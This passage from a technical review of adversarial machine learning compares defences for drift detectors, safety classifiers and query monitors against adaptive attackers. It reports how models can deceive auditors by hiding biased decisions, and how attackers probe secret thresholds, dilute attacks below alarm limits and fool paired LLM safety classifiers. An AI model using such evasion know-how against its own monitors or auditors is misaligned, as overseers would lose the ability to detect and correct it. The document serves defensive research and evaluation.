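where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to neighbours that got the same decision and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to those that got a different one. If these are 1 and 3, the score is 0.75 and the decision fits its surroundings. If they are 3 and 1, the score is 0.25, which suggests that the model has departed from its normal behaviour.

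The detection method, CAD-Detect, compares the scores of realistic cases with those of the altered copies the tool makes. A large difference suggests deception. Carmichael and Scheirer tested it on data about reoffending, credit risk and local crime rates, with simple models that based their decisions on race or gender.

| Tool | Difference, honest model | Difference, deceptive model | Thresholds that separated them |
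|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.12 |

The method separated every deceptive model from the honest ones, but with LIME it did so only within a very narrow range of thresholds. That range was about 0.01 wide, and the differences varied by about as much from one run to the next. An auditor who had to set the threshold in advance would do much better with SHAP.

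The repair method, CAD-Defend, discards altered copies with low scores and generates new ones until it has enough. On the reoffending data, this revealed the model's hidden use of race as an important factor. The repair was less complete in one test on the crime data, where CAD-Detect had flagged the model but LIME still did not rank race first.

Collecting realistic cases and sending the model thousands of queries can both be expensive. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model that deceives only occasionally, which would be harder to detect. They also did not study abstention. An auditor could treat "uncertain" as a possible decision and look for the features that lead to it. Those features might show which group to include in the reference data for a calibration check.

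Another approach is to hide which answers the auditor will use. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that a company can hide a difference of one percentage point in approval rates by changing two answers in an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups. Smaller groups make this easier. Their protocol makes the company answer a much larger set of queries, and the auditor secretly retrieves some of the answers. The company then has to change many more answers, and is more likely to change one that the auditor already knows.

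As a practical example of this concern, Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches itself and deleted the ones it found.

### Honest uncertainty about small groups

A model may often abstain on a group for an innocent reason, such as having few similar people in its training data. If the model is calibrated, its predictions for that group will also often be wrong. With Mirage, the model abstains on people whose outcomes it predicts correctly. An applicant can't tell from a single abstention which of these is happening, but an auditor with enough cases often can.

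Suppose the auditor suspects a particular group and finds 20 members for whom the model reported 60 per cent confidence. If the model was right about 19 of them, an honest model would do this well by chance only about once in 1,900 tries. At 75 per cent confidence, it would do so about once in 40, so an auditor who checked 40 groups at that level would expect about one false accusation even if the model were honest.

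Finding enough people to test is harder. According to *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), an auditor who can only sample from a real population needs on the order of $1/g^2$ fresh records to resolve a gap of $g$. A gap of 0.05 takes roughly 400 records. If the group makes up 2.2 per cent of applicants, the auditor would have to sample about 18,000 people to find 400 members.

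The auditor also needs the correct outcomes, but nobody knows whether a person who never got a loan would have repaid it. The auditor would have to use records from other lenders or from before this lender began to abstain, and dataset shift could make either a poor guide to current applicants.

Even clear evidence of low confidence doesn't prove intent, because ordinary training can also produce badly calibrated models. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate further. Training records would be better evidence because they could show that the lender singled out the group.

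A lender could also pass the calibration check and still treat a group unfairly. If it never collects useful data about certain applicants, its model will be genuinely uncertain about them, and they will face the same delays and paperwork as Mirage's victims. To detect this, a regulator would have to compare how often the model abstains on each group and how many of the people it abstains on eventually get a loan.

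## Which defences protect the whole system, and do they hold against an attacker who knows them?

The defences described so far each protect one part of the system. Robust training stabilises a detector's scores for single inputs, combined windows and robust kernels strengthen batch tests, a frozen reference blocks gradual poisoning, and checks before retraining keep out some bad updates. An operator can also protect the whole system by hiding part of it or limiting what outsiders learn from its responses. Any of these defences counts as strong only if it has withstood an attack by someone who knew how it worked.

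### Why the attacker has to know the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after a defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack to test it. The paper also recommends trying many attacks and taking the best one for each input. Suppose three attacks each fool a detector on a different 30 of 100 files. Their average success rate is 30 per cent, but an attacker who uses the best one for each file gets 90 files through.

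Tests with attackers who don't know the defence overstate protection, because an attack built for another target may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls such tests necessary but "of very limited utility", and notes that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable error in applying them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke all ten of the methods they examined for detecting altered images by designing an attack for each. Designers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks of this kind. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They still broke all thirteen defences they picked from leading conferences, using only well-known tools.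 A common mistake in the designers' tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve recent defences against harmful requests and against hidden instructions in documents. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt, stock attacks succeeded as rarely as 1 per cent of the time, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

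The 35 defences in these three studies are not a random sample, and none of the studies set out to test shift detectors. But work on drift has the same weakness. Kuppa and Le-Khac present their drift detector as robust to attackers, but they tested it against an attacker who knew nothing about the defence and used general-purpose methods to make inputs. The detector stayed stable when a fifth of the test inputs in each class came from this attacker, while competing detectors got much worse. It might do much worse against an attacker who targeted its particular distance measure.

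An attacker can know a system's design without knowing every secret in it. Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how a system works, and cryptographers rely only on the secrecy of a key, which they can replace if it leaks. A hidden part of a shift detector can serve as this key if using the system does not reveal it and the operator can easily replace it.

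### Keeping some features back for detection

In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) proposed using a hidden second model to detect attacks. They divide the features into two groups and train one model on each. The prediction model answers users, and the detection model never affects any answer, so an attacker who probes the service can learn to fool the prediction model but gets no information about the detection model. If the two models start to disagree more often than usual, the operator has reason to suspect an attack.

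The paper's example has two features. Legitimate inputs have the values (1, 1) and malicious ones (0, 0). If the prediction model uses both features, an attacker can discover this by probing and send (1, 1), which is identical to a legitimate input. If the prediction model uses only the first feature, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the attacker cannot learn by probing that the second feature matters. An attacker who changes only what seems necessary sends (1, 0). The prediction model accepts it, but the detection model, which uses the second feature, flags it as malicious.

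To divide the features fairly, Sethi and Kantardzic rank them by how well they separate the classes and deal them out in turn, like cards. For each input they set $D_t$ to 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree, and keep a running average

$$P_t = \lambda P_{t-1} + (1-\lambda) D_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The alarm goes off when $P_t$ differs from its normal value by more than $\theta$ standard deviations, with $\theta = 3$ in most tests. Experts then label the next $N$ inputs, and the system retrains only if accuracy has fallen.

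If $N = 500$, the normal disagreement rate is 5 per cent and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, the alarm threshold is 8 per cent. (The last three numbers are invented.) If an attack pushes disagreement to 50 per cent, the running average crosses the threshold after about 35 inputs. But dilution works here too. If the models disagree on 90 per cent of the attacker's inputs, the average stays below 8 per cent as long as those inputs make up less than about 3.5 per cent of the traffic.

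Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four datasets, including phishing pages and mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. Each stream had 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. The attacker began probing quietly at input 1,000 and attacking at input 10,000. The attack used only inputs that a model trained on the probes classified with confidence. The table gives percentage accuracy over the whole stream. MD3, an earlier detector by the same researchers, counts inputs the classifier is unsure about. After an alarm, the operator could keep the old division of features or make a new one.

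| Dataset | No updates | Every label known | MD3 | Hidden model, old division kept | Hidden model, new division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2 | 95.7 | 74.2 | 85.4 | 93.7 |
| Mouse movements | 74.3 | 97.7 | 73.9 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| Phishing | 68.9 | 93.8 | 68.5 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9 | 95.6 | 71.7 | 91.8 | 92.9 |

MD3 missed all of these attacks because the attacker avoided the region it monitors. The hidden model caught all of them and needed labels for only 2.5 to 5 per cent of the inputs. In longer streams with five successive attacks, accuracy fell to between 51 and 55 per cent without updates, but stayed between 88 and 97 per cent with the hidden model.

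This was a fair adaptive test of MD3 but not of the hidden model, because the attacker never knew which features the operator had held back. In the two-feature example, an attacker who knows about the second feature sends (1, 1), and both models accept it. This raises no alarm, and retraining on the same features can't help because they don't distinguish the attack from legitimate data.

Sethi and Kantardzic warn of one way an attacker might find the hidden features. Dividing the features again after each alarm moves hidden features into the model that faces the public, so a patient attacker could combine what several rounds reveal. They advise keeping the old division for as long as it works, even though doing so lowered accuracy by 8 points on the artificial data. They knew of no recorded attack of this kind and did not simulate one.

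They also assume that the attacker learns mainly by probing. The design hides how much each feature matters but not the features themselves. An attacker with their own collection of legitimate and malicious examples could rank the features without probing, much as the operator did, or copy a legitimate input in every respect that the attack allows. Such collections are often semi-public for malware, as an earlier section described.

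For honest users, the main drawback is a less accurate prediction model. On five security datasets, the less accurate of the two half-models scored between 0.1 and 4.2 percentage points below a single model with all the features. Hiding only a tenth of the features leaves more for prediction, but in the simulations it produced one or two false alarms on two of the four datasets.

### Comparing answers with a second classifier

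An operator can also keep the first classifier intact and run a second one beside it. Leong tested this with DeBERTa, the small safety classifier from the earlier experiments. An automated search altered 100 harmful prompts, and DeBERTa then scored 49 of them as safe, including two it had already scored as safe before the attack. Leong flagged a prompt when the two classifiers' scores differed by more than they did for 95 per cent of clean inputs.

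Comparison with Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 of the 49. When Leong added random text of the same length instead, it flagged only 6 of 49, so gibberish alone does not explain the result. A third classifier, Text-Moderation, flagged 46. The two together flagged 48, and adding another classifier caught nothing more.

Each added classifier also flags some clean prompts. At Leong's setting, one would flag about 50 in every 1,000, and two would flag between 50 and 100, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Leong did not adjust the thresholds to keep the combined false-positive rate constant. A general language model, gpt-4o-mini, caught 41 of the 49 under a different rule and flagged only 7 in 1,000 harmless prompts, but the operator has to run it on every prompt.

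These attackers had targeted only DeBERTa. Leong also checked whether their attacks happened to transfer to Llama Guard, and none of 50 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa changed Llama Guard's verdict. With 50 trials, the true transfer rate could still be as high as 7 per cent.

An attacker with full access to both models did much better. For this test, Leong used two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, saved at different stages of training. Both models passed the attacker's final input on 11 of 20 prompts, though some of those prompts needed no attack. Among the 13 prompts that both models had first scored as harmful, the attacker succeeded on 6. Leong notes that the search was imperfect, so a better one might succeed more often.

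Leong then made the attack penalise any disagreement between the two models, as an attacker worried about the alarm might. The first model still blocked 14 of 20 prompts, but it blocked only 3 of 10 in a replication with another pair of models, and 10 of 20 fresh prompts on the original pair. Leong had recorded scores from before the attack for only half of the first 20 prompts and for none of the replication, so the results don't show how many of the prompts that passed would have passed without the attack.

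The full-access tests used two closely related models. A pair with different designs might be harder to fool together, but Leong did not test that for Llama Guard. The choice of Llama Guard would also be hard to keep secret, since anyone can download it and an attacker only has to guess that the operator uses it. Changing the second classifier from time to time would make it more like a replaceable key, but Leong did not test this either.

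### Secret and random settings

The easiest measure is to keep the detector's threshold secret, so that an attacker doesn't know exactly how large a change will pass. This has little effect on honest users, except that they find it harder to contest a decision. But an attacker can work out the threshold by seeing which inputs the detector flags. In the earlier bank example, ten payments were enough to find a secret limit to within €10.

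A random threshold is harder to pin down, but a patient attacker who knows the scheme can stay below the lowest possible value. Suppose the operator of the KS test with 100 scores on each side picks one of its three earlier thresholds, 0.192, 0.230 or 0.276, at random for each window. Ignoring sampling noise, the attacker can swap 19 inputs in every window without causing an alarm, while swapping 23 causes an alarm in a third of windows and swapping 27 causes one in two-thirds.

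The false alarm rate averages about 2 per cent. A fixed threshold with the same rate would be 0.214 and would let 21 swapped inputs through. Randomising the threshold therefore means a patient attacker can swap two fewer inputs in every hundred. But it helps an attacker who needs only one window, because swapping 27 inputs works a third of the time, while the fixed threshold would always catch it.

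Attackers can also average the randomness out. Tramèr and colleagues describe the standard technique for models with random parts. The attacker needs to know which way to change an input $x$, so they run the model many times and average the directions:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[f_r(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x),$$

where $f_r$ is the model's output with random draw $r$. The same idea works with yes-or-no answers. If the bank draws a new limit for every payment, a customer can repeat one amount. After 30 accepted payments of the same size, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the bank flags fewer than one in ten. The randomness makes probing slower without preventing it. It also means that the bank flags one honest customer and not another for the same payment, which is hard to justify to either.

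Random window lengths give more protection. Suppose a KS test at the 5 per cent level compares adjacent windows in a stream that alternates between two completely different kinds of input. With fixed windows of 100, an attacker can send up to 59 inputs of one kind in a row before switching, without ever raising an alarm. If the operator keeps drawing new window lengths at random between 50 and 150, only runs of 15 or fewer avoid detection at every length. An attacker who knows this range can still use short runs, but can no longer concentrate the attack in one long run.

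The random window lengths must span a wide range. Any length from 83 to 121 misses a stream that switches every 50 inputs, so drawing lengths from 90 to 110 would not help. A wide range has drawbacks, because a window of 50 misses smaller changes and a window of 150 takes longer to fill. An operator with enough computing power could run many lengths at once and get the same protection without randomness, but would have to raise the thresholds to limit false alarms.

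Random sampling times help an operator who can't monitor all traffic. Suppose a team can fully examine one hour of traffic a day. If it always examines the hour from 2 a.m., an attacker who knows this can avoid the check by attacking at noon. If it picks the hour at random each day, an attacker who strikes for one hour every day has a 72 per cent chance of being checked at least once within 30 days. This works even if the attacker knows the policy, because the policy doesn't reveal which hour will be picked. Honest users don't notice the checks. A single one-hour attack still has a 23 in 24 chance of escaping them.

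These figures for thresholds, windows and sampling times were calculated for idealised detectors, not measured in experiments. Real traffic is noisier, and the noise would sometimes expose the attacker and sometimes hide them.

### Limits on responses and queries

Secrets last longer if the system reveals less. The clearest evidence comes from the query monitors described earlier, which check for suspiciously similar queries. Their history also shows why a single adaptive test is not enough.

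*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, which proposed the idea, also introduced the first attack against it, in which the attacker transforms each query so that it doesn't resemble the previous one. Later monitors, including *Blacklight*, withstood that attack, and the *Blacklight* paper reported that no attack succeeded against it. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that uses each rejection or ban to learn which queries the monitor will flag as similar. They used it to improve six existing attacks, which they tested against four active monitors. Success rates rose from close to zero against the best monitor to almost 100 per cent on several datasets.

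Feng and colleagues' attacker learned enough from the responses to attack without having to know which monitor the operator had installed, or whether there was one. Feng and colleagues also modified the monitors in several ways to counter the attack, but it still succeeded most of the time.

Withholding the response would remove that source of information. An operator can accept a suspicious file as usual and inspect it privately, or delay a ban as described earlier. This works well for batch alarms, which users never need to see, but poorly for filters that must block harmful requests, because an attacker can see whether a payment arrived or a program ran. Silently accepting a harmful input also exposes other people to it until someone inspects it.

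Delaying decisions is a milder version of this defence. If the bank announces its decisions once a day, a customer who searches for the limit by repeatedly halving the range needs ten days instead of a few minutes. But a customer with 31 accounts can try 31 amounts at once, narrowing the limit to a range of about €310 on the first day and to within €10 on the second. This faster search triggers many more flags. The delay also makes every honest customer wait a day for every payment.

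Limits on the number of queries similarly do little against a search that needs ten payments, but they do more against attacks on images that need thousands of queries. The Blacklight paper estimates that an attacker who waited for each daily reset would need about three years to finish the fastest successful attack. The attack by Feng and colleagues avoids this wait by learning to send queries that the monitor accepts.

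If the monitor counts queries separately for each account, the attacker can open more accounts. Blacklight avoids this by comparing queries from all users, but honest users' queries can then match one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that stills from a security camera are nearly identical and may look like an attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports the same problem with comparing single queries and adds that attackers can adjust the size of their steps to stay below the similarity threshold. The operator has to balance protection against errors on honest queries, and *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that only tests with a properly adaptive attacker can show how well a defence does this.

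*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that researchers have also proposed monitors to defend against attempts to copy a model, since some of those rely on sending many similar queries too. Monitors could slow an attacker who builds a surrogate from the system's answers, but would not affect one who trains a surrogate on data collected elsewhere.

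### Checking random inputs against true labels

Every measure so far relies on the attacker not knowing something or on the attack leaving a trace in the data. Random label checks rely on neither, because the operator picks some inputs at random, regardless of the detector's output, and has an expert determine their correct labels. An attacker can't lower a malicious file's chance of selection by making it look ordinary to every model.

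The limit is the number of checks. If a share $q$ of the accepted files is malicious and the operator checks $n$ of them, the probability of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

The company that can examine about 80 files a day could use 8 of those examinations to check accepted files at random, which makes 240 checks in 30 days. If 1 per cent of accepted files are malware, it has a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 per cent are, the chance is 21 per cent. An attacker who knows about the checks will therefore send fewer files, which at least limits the damage.

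Random checks also reveal real drift, in which the right answers change but the inputs do not. The checks take reviewers' time and may delay honest users whose inputs are selected. They also depend on the expert labelling inputs correctly. Sethi and Kantardzic mention that an adversary might influence the labelling itself, but leave that problem to later research.

Choosing inputs to label at random is an inefficient way to learn about an attack that has already set off an alarm. Sethi and Kantardzic compared random selection with a method that uses up to half the labels on inputs where their two models disagree and the rest on inputs where they agree. On artificial data with 5 per cent malicious inputs and 25 labels available, random selection found about one malicious input, while the other method found about twelve. The F1 score for the whole stream was 0.66 with random selection and 0.84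 with the other method.

That advantage depends on the hidden model staying secret. If the attacker fools both models, the malicious inputs all lie where the models agree. The method labels about a dozen inputs there, and about half the time none of them would be malicious. The comparison also covers only labels that the operator collected after an alarm, and an attacker who fools both models causes no alarm. Regular random checks would continue without one.

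### How the measures compare

The table sets these measures side by side. Where the evidence is a calculation, the result assumes the idealised conditions described above.

| Measure | Attack addressed | Evidence | Result against an adaptive attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden detection model | Evasion learned by probing | Simulated attacks on four datasets | Unknown: Sethi and Kantardzic never gave the attacker the hidden features | 0.1 to 4.2 points of accuracy on five datasets |
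| Second classifier | Prompts altered to fool the first | One or two extra classifiers flagged 37 to 48 of 49 | With full access, both models passed 11 of 20 prompts, some of which needed no attack | About 50 flags per 1,000 clean inputs for each classifier |
| Secret threshold | Changes just below the limit | The bank example | Ten probes find the limit if flags are visible | Decisions harder to contest |
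| Random threshold | Changes just below the limit | Calculation | 19 swapped inputs pass instead of 21 | Unequal treatment of similar cases |
| Random window lengths | Bursts timed to fit the window | Calculation | Longest safe run falls from 59 inputs to 15 | Short windows miss small changes, long ones react late |
| Random sampling times | Attacks between scheduled checks | Calculation | 72 per cent chance of catching a daily one-hour attack within 30 days | Most single attacks escape |
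| Delayed responses | Step-by-step probing | Calculation | With 31 accounts, the search takes two days | Honest users wait |
| Query monitors and limits | Probing with many similar queries | Six attacks on four monitors | Success rose from near zero to almost 100 per cent | Rejection of similar honest queries |
| Random label checks | Any attack that looks normal | Calculation | 91 per cent chance of discovery in 30 days if 1 per cent of accepted files are malware | Reviewers' time |

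Combining several of these measures does not necessarily protect a system better than using one alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that a complex defence often fails once the attacker concentrates on one or two important components. In several cases, adding a defence to a model trained on altered images made the model less robust. The parts of a shift detection system can also undermine one another. For example, a hidden detection model loses much of its value if the system visibly rejects an input after every disagreement, because the attacker can use the rejections to probe the hidden model.
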